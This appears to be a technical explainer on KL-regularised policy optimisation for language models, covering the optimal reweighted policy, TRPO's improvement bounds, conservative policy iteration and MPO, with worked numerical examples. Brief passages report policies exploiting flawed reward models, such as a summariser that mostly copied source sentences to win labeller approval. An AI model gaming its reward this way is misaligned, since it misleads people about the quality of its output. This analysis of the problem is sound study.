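# KL-regularised policy optimisation and monotonic improvement in iterative value-based alignment

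## The KL-regularised objective and what it means to improve it

KL-regularised policy optimisation is a family of methods for changing how a language model responds. A developer starts with a trained model, chooses a way to score responses, and looks for a new model whose responses score higher on average but stay close to what the original would have written. To keep the two models close, the objective includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model fitted to people's judgements, usually takes this form.

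Many of these methods work in rounds. In each round, the developer estimates a value function, which gives the expected final reward for a partial response, and uses it to build a new policy. The next round starts from that policy. Several such methods have proofs of monotonic improvement, meaning that a specified quantity does not fall from one round to the next. The choice of quantity matters because a policy can improve on the training objective while its reward falls, or the reverse, and in either case people may like its responses less.

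### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software samples one, appends it, and carries on until the response ends. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

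In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, π, each prefix (the prompt plus the tokens so far) is a state, and each next token is an action. The reward r(x, y) is given only when the response is complete, so choosing earlier tokens well requires an estimate of the reward they will lead to.

For a single prompt, dropping x from the notation, the regularised objective is

J_β(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

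and both averages run over responses y that π writes. The first term is the raw reward. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β is the price of one unit of KL in units of reward; with natural logarithms that unit is the nat. The KL is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The KL penalty is asymmetric because it averages over π's own responses. A policy that always writes one response incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), where p is the probability of that response under the reference, so the penalty is large for a rare response and small for a common one. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that a policy which gives any positive probability to a response the reference can never produce has an infinite KL and an objective of minus infinity, however high its reward.

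A completion's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the penalty splits over tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which adds the reward model's score at the end of the completion and penalises each token by β times the difference between its log-probabilities under π and π_ref.

### Where the penalty came from

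The objective is older than its use on chat models. KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control that Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others developed from about 2007, studies an agent that maximises task reward while staying near a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, applied this to sequence generation. The prior policy was a sequence model trained on data, and the new policy maximised expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL, which is J_β/β with β = c. In 2019 Jaques's group used the penalty for dialogue, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to people's choices among four candidate texts. By 2022 the method was common, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley complained in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed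 as Bayesian inference* that the penalty had become popular without being well understood.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps outputs varied. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, since that model was trained on samples from the original policy and has to extrapolate elsewhere. Finally, the penalty was part of the task itself in their style experiments, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) emphasises the second reason, because a policy that exploits flaws in the reward model can end up producing nonsense.

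Korbak and colleagues give a different argument for the penalty that does not depend on a flawed reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even if the reward and exploration are perfect. They call this distribution collapse. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may only want the best output, but they answer that a full distribution also carries usable information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

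The choice of β is a practical one, with little guidance from theory. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they varied β during training to keep the KL near a target of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Varying β changes the objective, so these runs have no single J_β to improve.

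### The best policy and the distance to it

The problem has an exact solution, and a short substitution gives it. Define

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), summing over all responses y, and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective, and the two terms containing π_ref cancel:

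J_β(π) = β log Z − β E[log(π(y)/π*(y))] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments agree. So π* is the unique maximiser, its score is β log Z, and every other policy falls short by a known amount:

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

π* is an exponential reweighting of π_ref, obtained by multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalising. With many prompts, the same argument applies to each one separately. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) concisely states both this solution and its rearranged form, which expresses the reward in terms of its optimal policy.

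By this identity, J_β rises exactly when KL(π‖π*) falls, so proving that J_β does not fall from one round to the next is the same as proving that KL(π‖π*) does not rise. This holds even if the network cannot represent π* exactly, though the direction of the divergence then matters. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, within a limited class of policies, the one that maximises J_β is the one that minimises KL(π‖π*), so a policy fitted to π* by another measure, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can score lower on J_β. For a wide class of regularisers, the shortfall of a suboptimal policy is a Bregman divergence, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) notes that for KL regularisation this is itself a KL divergence.

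Some work constrains the KL divergence instead of penalising it, maximising the raw reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution has the same reweighted form, with Δ determining β. It also proves that any policy that meets the constraint and has expected reward within ε of the best must satisfy KL(π‖π*) ≤ ε/β. Two different training methods that both get nearly the best reward under the same KL limit must therefore have found nearly the same distribution.

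None of this says how to sample from π*, because Z is a sum over every possible response. The token-level version is more useful. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, state it for general sequential problems, and for text it runs as follows. Start from complete responses, where the optimal regularised value V* equals the reward, and work backwards. Write Q*(s, a) for the value V* of the prefix s with token a added. Then

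V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β), summing over tokens a

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β)

This V* is a regularised value because it includes the KL penalty for the tokens still to come. The gap splits in the same way. Zhou and colleagues write out the log-ratio of π to π* at each token, average it over responses that π generates, and sum over the steps. The intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving β times the expected sum of KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s)) over the tokens of a response. Only prefixes that π reaches enter the sum, so bad choices at other prefixes do not add to the gap.

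### A two-token example

Take β = 1 and a model whose first token is either A or B, each with reference probability 0.5. A always ends with reward 0.5. B ends with reward 5 with reference probability 0.01, and with reward 0 otherwise. There are three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.400 |
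| B, then success | 5 | 0.005 | 0.742 | 0.360 |
| B, then failure | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Total | | 1 | 2.061 | 1 |

The reference has a raw reward of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.275. Its KL from itself is zero, so its objective is 0.275 as well.

Under the optimal policy, B has probability 0.360 + 0.240 = 0.60. The policy's expected raw reward is 0.400 × 0.5 + 0.360 × 5 = 2.00, and its objective is log Z = log 2.061 = 0.723. The difference, about 1.28, is its KL divergence from π_ref. The gap identity also holds. Computed from unrounded probabilities, KL(π_ref‖π*) is 0.1117 − 0.0214 + 0.3581 = 0.4484, which equals the gap in the objective, 0.7234 − 0.2750.

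Which first token is better can depend on which policy writes the rest of the response. If the reference does, B has an expected reward of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, a tenth of A's. The optimal policy π* still prefers B because it also changes what comes after B, raising the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.60. The regularised value of B is log(0.01 × e⁵ + 0.99) = 0.906, against 0.5 for A.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

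The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues make this precise with a fictitious yes-or-no variable, "this response is optimal", which is true of a response y with probability exp(r(y)/β). This is a valid probability only if the reward is never positive, which we can ensure by subtracting a constant from every reward without changing π*. The posterior over responses, given that the variable is true, is then exactly π*. In the example, the prior odds of A against a successful B are 100 to 1. The likelihood favours a successful B by a factor of exp(5 − 0.5), about 90, so the posterior odds are 1.11 to 1, as in the table.

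On this reading, J_β/β is the evidence lower bound. It never exceeds log Z, the log-probability of the evidence, and the gap between them is KL(π‖π*). Korbak and colleagues write that J_β is proportional to −KL(π‖π*), but the exact relation also includes the constant β log Z. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a large β gives a modest update of the prior, and that the model treats the evidence as absolute truth when β approaches zero.

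The main practical benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One can train the weights, or sample from the frozen model and keep the right samples. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the second method to agents that can be used only through an interface, without access to their weights. It runs several copies of the agent in parallel and periodically uses a learned value function to select promising runs to duplicate and poor ones to drop. In three test environments this beat prompting, and with enough computation at test time it also beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the weights.

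The view is less complete as an explanation of training. Korbak and colleagues admit that it offers limited help in choosing settings and does not explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

### Distance from the original model and distance from the last policy

Iterative methods often involve a second KL divergence, measured from the previous round's policy, π_k. While the KL from π_ref in J_β helps determine which policy is best, this one keeps each update small, usually because the developer has estimated values from π_k's own responses and can trust the estimates only near π_k. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF at the time, has a built-in step-wise regulariser of this kind, separate from any penalty for moving away from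 the original model.

With both terms present, the step limit affects the speed and leaves the destination alone. Suppose each round maximises J_β(π) − λ KL(π‖π_k) exactly, for some λ > 0. The same substitution as before gives a new policy proportional to

π*(y)^(β/(β+λ)) × π_k(y)^(λ/(β+λ))

which is a weighted geometric average of the optimum and the last policy. A large λ means short steps. Repeated rounds still converge on π*.

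If the developer drops π_ref and measures KL only from the previous round's policy, a moving reference, each round reweights the last result again. After k exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β), so the effective penalty coefficient on KL from the original model has fallen from β to β/k. In the example, the first round produces π*. The second raises the probability of a successful B to 0.98 and the raw reward from 2.00 to 4.92, but its KL from the original model is 5.13. J_β therefore drops to about −0.2, well below its value at π_ref, even though each round exactly maximised its own objective.

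### What can rise when a policy "improves"

Five policies from the example, all scored with β = 1 against the original reference, show how loosely raw reward and the regularised objective hang together:

| Policy | Raw reward | KL from reference | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Optimum π* | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.723 |
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.193 |
| Always B with success | 5.00 | 5.30 | −0.298 |
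| Two rounds, moving reference | 4.92 | 5.13 | −0.205 |

The policy with the highest possible reward has the lowest objective value in the table. Moving from it to π* raises J_β by about 1.02 but lowers the reward by 3 units.

One inequality does connect the two columns. Raw reward is always at least J_β, because the penalty is never negative. The penalty is zero at the reference, so a method that starts there and never lets J_β fall keeps the raw reward at or above the reference's level. The raw reward can still fall from one round to the next, but not below that level.

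The same separation appears at the optimum. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tasks where the reward is the probability of a correct answer, and proves that the penalty over the full policy leaves the best regularised policy strictly short of perfect correctness. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on β. If the reference is right with probability q, the formula for π* gives a success rate of q e^(1/β) / (q e^(1/β) + 1 − q). For q = 0.1, that is only 0.23 when β = 1, but above 0.999 when β = 0.1. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* similarly warns that a learning algorithm that loses very little on the regularised objective need not do well on ordinary reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines the regularised objective and true reward as separate quantities,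 and measures the shortfall in true reward against two optima, the best policy for reward alone and the best one under the penalty.

In practice r is a proxy reward, the output of a learned model. The algebra above works for any r, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement in the quality people actually want. In an early example from Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But the model was mostly copying, and whole sentences from the source made up 71% of its output sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the intended quality, perhaps because copying is quick to check and rarely inaccurate.

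The same thing happens in the example if the "successful" B scores well only because of an error in the reward model and is worth nothing to a reader, while A really is worth 0.5. Moving from the reference to π* still raises the objective from 0.275 to 0.723 and the measured reward from 0.275 to 2.00, but the expected value to the reader falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

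## Trust Region Policy Optimization: a lower bound on each step

Value estimates from a policy's own responses are reliable only for policies close to it. A changed policy reaches prefixes that were rare or absent in those responses, and its choices there also affect its reward, so an update that looks good on the old data can make the policy worse. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm for robot control and video games, is based on a theorem, extended from a 2002 result, that bounds how much worse an update can make the policy.

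Both results concern general reinforcement learning problems, in which rewards can arrive at any step and a reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, with no KL penalty, and η(π) is its expected value under policy π. V_π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q_π(s, a) is the same after action a. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is how much better a is than π's average choice at s, so its average over π's actions is zero.

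### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the change in return between any two policies:

η(π′) − η(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ)], averaging over trajectories that π′ generates

The proof uses the fact that each advantage is the expected value of r(sₜ) + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ). In the discounted sum, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total discounted reward minus V_π(s₀). Under π′, the expected total discounted reward is η(π′), and the expected value of V_π(s₀) is η(π) because both policies have the same distribution of starting states.

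The two-token example illustrates the lemma, with γ = 1, the reference as the old policy and π* as the new one. At the first token the reference's value is 0.275, so A has an advantage of 0.225 and B has −0.225. After B the value is 0.05, so success has an advantage of 4.95 and failure has −0.05. π* writes B with probability 0.6 and then succeeds with probability 0.6. Its first token contributes 0.4 × 0.225 − 0.6 × 0.225 = −0.045, and its second contributes 0.6 × (0.6 × 4.95 − 0.4 × 0.05) = 1.77. The sum is 1.725, which equals the rise in raw reward from 0.275 to 2.00.

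A new policy whose expected advantage is zero or more at every state therefore cannot have a lower return. Exact policy iteration, which picks the best-valued action everywhere, meets this condition. When the values are estimated, the new policy will usually choose a worse action in some states. Kakade and Langford cite an older result that a greedy update can then reduce the return by up to 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the values, which is 198 times that error when γ = 0.99.

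### A surrogate that keeps the old states

The lemma is hard to optimise directly because the average runs over states that the new policy visits, and those change with every candidate. The surrogate objective uses the old policy's states instead:

L_π(π′) = η(π) + Σₛ ρ_π(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_π(s, a)

Here ρ_π(s) is the old policy's expected discounted number of visits to s. The surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same gradient at π′ = π, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other, but the gradient alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

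In the two-token example, the surrogate weights the second token by 0.5, the reference's probability of writing B, so it estimates π*'s reward as 1.705 when the true reward is 2.00. The surrogate can also overestimate the reward. Suppose that A always ends with reward 0, and that the old policy writes B one time in a hundred and then always earns 1. A new policy that always writes B and then always earns −1 has a true reward of −1 but a surrogate value of 0.98, because the surrogate weights the change in the second token by only 0.01, the old policy's probability of writing B.

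### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's remedy was to move only a little way at a time. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, fits an approximately greedy policy π_g and mixes it into the old one at every state:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π_g(a|s)

The chance that the new policy has taken no action from π_g before step t is (1 − α)ᵗ, and in that case it reaches each state as often as the old policy would. The surrogate can go wrong only after the first departure. Let 𝔸 be π_g's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest size of its expected advantage at any state. The gain in return is then at least

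α/(1−γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1−α))]

which is positive for a small enough α whenever 𝔸 is positive. So π_g may choose badly at some states as long as it does well on average. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, R, and show that α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, 𝔸 = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

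The full algorithm estimates 𝔸 from samples in each round and stops when the estimate is too low to be sure of a gain. With high probability, every update before that point improves the return from a restart distribution, a spread of starting states that the developer chooses so that the algorithm also learns about rarely visited ones. Kakade and Langford say that an update cannot in general improve both this return and the return from the task's own starting states. How far the final policy falls short of the best one depends on coverage, here the ratio of how often the best policy visits each state to how often the learned policy does.

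Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks because sampling from the mixture requires keeping every network in it. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration yet keeps the per-step guarantee with function approximators such as neural networks.

### The bound for general policies

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies by replacing the mixing weight α with a distance between them. With ε now the largest absolute advantage of any action at any state,

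η(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C maxₛ KL(π(·|s)‖π′(·|s)), where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

The main proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" compares the old and new policies as if they ran side by side. Let α be the largest total variation distance between them at any state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Two distributions at distance α can be sampled with shared randomness so that they give the same action with probability 1 − α. The old policy's expected advantage is zero at every state, so only disagreements contribute to the new policy's expected advantage, which is at most 2αε in absolute value, where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action at any state.

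The surrogate is in error at step t only if the policies have already disagreed, since otherwise they are in the same state. The probability of an earlier disagreement is at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ, and the two expected advantages can then differ by at most 4αε. Multiplying these and adding up the discounted errors over all steps gives

|η(π′) − L_π(π′)| ≤ 4α²γε/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))) ≤ 4α²γε/(1−γ)²

The error depends on α² because the policies must disagree twice, once to reach a different state and again to act differently there. The KL form follows because the squared total variation distance is never more than the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives a sharper bound of half the KL divergence, which would halve C. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) use Pinsker's inequality to justify the KL constraint in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, and also extend the theorem to a family of other divergences.

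*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to language-model agents whose networks are later pruned or quantised, and derives a condition under which an update improves the altered policy with high probability.

### Why the return cannot fall

Call the right-hand side of the bound Mₖ(π′) when the old policy is πₖ. At π′ = πₖ the average advantage and the KL are both zero, so Mₖ(πₖ) = η(πₖ). If each round chooses the policy πₖ₊₁ that maximises Mₖ, then

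η(πₖ₊₁) ≥ Mₖ(πₖ₊₁) ≥ Mₖ(πₖ) = η(πₖ)

The first step is the bound, and the second holds because πₖ was a candidate in the maximisation. The maximisation need not be exact, since any policy that scores at least as well as πₖ on Mₖ is enough. The argument does require exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues leave out estimation error for simplicity and say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. The argument guarantees only that the return does not fall, so it does not show that the policy approaches the best one.

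### How large the penalty is

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 4 × 0.99/0.0001 = 39,600. A step with a largest KL of 0.01 therefore has a penalty of 396, while the surrogate can rise by at most 20. This is because a KL of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of at most 0.1, so the expected advantage at each state is at most 0.2, and the discounted visits add up to 100. The gain can exceed the penalty only if the largest KL is below about 0.000026, some 400 times smaller than 0.01.

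Some of this error comes from the last simplification in the proof. The tighter expression before it gives an error of about 36 at the same distance, instead of 396, but that is still more than the largest possible gain. C grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the region the theorem allows contains only the old policy.

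### What the practical algorithm does

In practice, TRPO drops C and maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit, δ, on the KL from the previous policy. The limit applies to the KL averaged over the states that the previous policy visits, because a separate constraint at every state would be impractical. TRPO estimates the advantages from samples.

In each iteration, TRPO collects trajectories and uses the conjugate gradient method to find a direction, treating the surrogate as linear and the KL as quadratic. It also uses the quadratic approximation to compute the longest step that should keep the KL within δ. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate actually improves and the average KL is within δ. Schulman and colleagues found that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed.

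Neither check measures the new policy's return. A state that the old policy visits one time in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the average KL even if the KL there is 10, and a sample may miss it. If the new policy visits that state often, the return can fall sharply. The theorem rules this out by using the maximum KL over states, and the proof that the return never decreases does not hold if the average replaces the maximum.

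*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that uses an average divergence. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a weaker guarantee for TRPO: a step that solves its constrained problem exactly can lower the return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage at any state. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this limit is 1,400. The performance difference lemma alone limits the loss to ε/(1−γ) = 100, so the result adds nothing at these settings. Achiam and colleagues also give an update that penalises the square root of the average KL, which would restore monotonic improvement. They expect its steps to be small when γ is close to 1, and use a KL limit in their own algorithm.

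Later tests of the practical algorithm support the concern. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that TRPO keeps the mean KL within its limit, but that this does not enforce the limit on the maximum KL that the theory needs. The true reward also did not always rise when the surrogate did, even with many samples.

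### The control experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots (a swimmer, a hopper and a walker) and on the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. The robots received reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort, and the hopper got a bonus for staying upright. Their policies were networks with 364 to 8,206 parameters, trained for 200 iterations with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. One version of TRPO used ordinary trajectories. The other, called vine, restarted the simulator from chosen states and tried several actions from each, which gives better advantage estimates but needs more simulation.

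The paper reports results as learning curves averaged over five runs, with no table of final scores. Both versions of TRPO solved all four tasks and found the best solutions. The natural policy gradient, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient where TRPO uses a KL limit, did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, even with its step size tuned. Two gradient-free search methods did poorly on the larger problems. These results are good evidence for choosing step sizes with a KL limit. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) similarly reports that using a fixed penalty coefficient with a simpler optimiser was not enough to imitate TRPO's monotonic improvement.

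The evidence for using the average KL in place of the maximum is weaker. Schulman and colleagues could run the maximum-KL version only on the cart-pole task, with a six-parameter policy, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL version. The learning curves also don't establish monotonic improvement, since an average over five runs can rise while individual runs fall. Schulman and colleagues write that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

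For Atari games the paper does report scores, from a single run per game with a 33,500-parameter network:

| Game | Human | Deep Q-learning | Tree search with supervised training | TRPO | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425.2 | 859.5 |
| Breakout | 31.0 | 168.0 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 534.6 | 430.8 |
| Pong | −3.0 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
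| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,908.6 | 788.4 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568.4 | 450.2 |

At least one version of TRPO beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, but neither version matched the tree-search method on any game. Schulman and colleagues warn that scores varied substantially between runs and that they had no time to measure this variation, so the small differences in score mean little.

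### Raw return and the regularised objective

TRPO measures KL from the previous round's policy, and its theorem does not include the original reference policy. The theorem therefore covers the discounted raw return. In the two-token example, a series of small steps from π* to the policy that always writes B and succeeds could raise the raw reward at each step yet lower J_β overall.

A developer can bring the reference policy back in by subtracting the usual per-token penalty, β times the log-ratio of π to π_ref, from the reward. The theorem requires a reward function that stays the same when the policy changes, but this one depends on the policy. If the developer fixes the penalties at πₖ's log-ratios for the length of a round, the theorem covers the return under those fixed penalties. The new policy's regularised objective, discounted in the same way, is lower than that return by β times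 the expected discounted sum of KL(πₖ₊₁(·|s)‖πₖ(·|s)) over the tokens it writes. The update must therefore raise the return under the fixed penalties by at least this much to keep the regularised objective from falling. Soft policy iteration avoids this extra KL term by including the new policy's own penalty in each update.

The log-ratio terms in the reward can also increase C. A log-ratio can grow without bound as either policy's probability for a token approaches zero. Because ε is the largest advantage over all states and actions, one such token can increase the penalty on every step.

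## Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation and soft policy iteration: improvement by reweighting

TRPO's theorem needs a large penalty because the theorem covers every possible new policy, including one that chooses worse actions at some states. Exponential reweighting with exact values never lowers the expected action value at any state, so by the performance difference lemma it cannot lower the return, however far the policy moves. Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO), an algorithm for robot control, reweights the latest policy, which raises the raw return. Soft policy iteration, in its KL form, reweights the fixed reference and raises J_β.

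### The two steps of MPO

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) starts from the Bayesian view of the objective. MPO uses expectation maximisation (EM) to try to raise the evidence lower bound, here on the log-probability that the agent succeeds at its task. EM is a statistical method that alternates between improving an auxiliary distribution, q, and improving a model's parameters.

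The first step estimates Q_π, the raw value of each action under the current policy π, and reweights π:

q(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(Q_π(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(Q_π(s, a)/β), summing over actions a

This is the best q for a single step, given a penalty of β per nat of KL from π, if π chooses every later action. The second step trains a network π_θ to imitate q by minimising KL(q‖π_θ), averaged over sampled states. The fitted network becomes π in the next round, so the reference policy changes each round.

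In practice, MPO represents q only as weights on sampled actions. It draws states from a store of past experience, samples several actions from π at each, and weights them by exp(Q/β). It then trains the policy network on these weighted actions as if they were labelled examples. Because rewards differ in scale between tasks, Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit the average KL(q‖π) to 0.1 and compute the β that meets this limit in each round, rather than fixing β.

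They also limit how far the fitted network can move from π, and found that this greatly increased stability. For their Gaussian policies, this second limit is 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the covariance, so the policy can quickly change which actions it favours while it continues to explore. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) describes the same fit as maximum likelihood with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy.

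### Why exact reweighting cannot lower the return

The proof uses a Bellman operator, which takes any estimate V of the value of each state and returns a new estimate that looks one step further ahead. For q, with KL measured from π, the operator is

(TV)(s) = Σ q(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)] − β KL(q(·|s)‖π(·|s))

where s′ is the next state. In text, s′ is the prefix s with token a added.

Start with V_π, the raw value of the old policy. If q were equal to π, the KL would be zero and the operator would return V_π unchanged. The reweighted q maximises the right-hand side at each state, by the same substitution that gave π* its formula, so it does at least as well as π:

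TV_π ≥ V_π at every state

The operator is also monotone, which means that raising V at some states cannot lower TV anywhere. This is because V enters only through an average with non-negative weights, and the reward and KL terms do not depend on it. Applying T to both sides of the inequality therefore preserves it, and repeating this gives

V_π ≤ TV_π ≤ T²V_π ≤ T³V_π ≤ …

TⁿV_π is the value of following q for n steps, with the KL penalty, and π after that. As n grows, it approaches the regularised value of following q throughout. For text of limited length, it reaches that value after finitely many steps, even at γ = 1. So q's regularised value is at least V_π at every state, and its raw value is at least as high as its regularised value because the penalty is never negative.

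This argument doesn't require a large β or a small step. Unlike TRPO's proof, it also holds when only the average KL is limited, which is how MPO chooses β in practice. With exact values, reweighting applies the same formula at every state, so it improves or preserves the choice of action even at rarely visited states.

The inequality can hold with equality. Reweighting cannot give probability to an action that π never takes, so it leaves a deterministic policy unchanged, however poor that policy is.

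### The size of the gain

The one-step gain has an exact formula. Taking logarithms of the definition of q gives

log(q(a|s)/π(a|s)) = Q_π(s, a)/β − log Z(s)

Averaged over q, the left-hand side is KL(q‖π). Averaged over π, it is −KL(π‖q). Subtracting one average from the other removes log Z(s):

E_q[Q_π] − E_π[Q_π] = β [KL(q‖π) + KL(π‖q)]

By the performance difference lemma, the total gain in raw return is the discounted sum of these one-step gains over the states that q visits. For large β, the one-step gain is about the variance of Q_π under π, divided by β. As β approaches zero, q concentrates on the best action available to π, as in ordinary policy iteration.

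In the two-token example with β = 1, the first round starts from the reference, whose raw values are 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. So q raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.611, which increases the raw reward by only 0.050 at this token. After B, q raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 0.600, which adds 2.949 to the raw reward from there. Since B has probability 0.389 under q, the total gain is 0.050 + 0.389 × 2.949 = 1.198, which takes the raw reward from 0.275 to 1.47.

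The KL from the reference is 0.840, so J_β rises from 0.275 to 0.633. This is short of the optimal 0.723 because q's first-token probabilities were computed as if the second token would be sampled from the reference. The KL at the second token alone is 2.09, whereas TRPO's theorem permits no policy change at γ = 1.

Any β works when the values are exact, but a larger β protects against errors in them. Suppose every estimate of Q_π is within u of the true value, and let D be the total variation distance between q and π at a state. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL is at least 2D², so the estimated gain is at least 4βD². The errors can distort it by at most 2uD, so the true gain is at least 4βD² − 2uD, which is never below −u²/(4β). For u = 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return can fall by at most 0.25 in total. For a greedy update, the older result that Kakade and Langford cite gives a limit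 of 19.8.

### What the fitting step costs

The theorem's guarantee applies to q, but the next round uses the network. The guarantee also holds for the network if it matches q exactly at every state. Otherwise, the network's return can fall, even if the values are exact.

Suppose that two prompts make up 60% and 40% of the data, and that a network choosing between tokens X and Y cannot distinguish the prompts. X earns 10 on the first prompt, Y earns 100 on the second, and the other token earns nothing in each case. If the network gives each token probability 0.5, its expected return is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23. With β = 1, q puts almost all its probability on the better token for each prompt. The network that best fits q gives X the average of q's two probabilities, about 0.6, for an expected return of about 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 40 = 19.6. The return falls because the fit depends on how often q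 prefers each token and not on how much the rewards differ.

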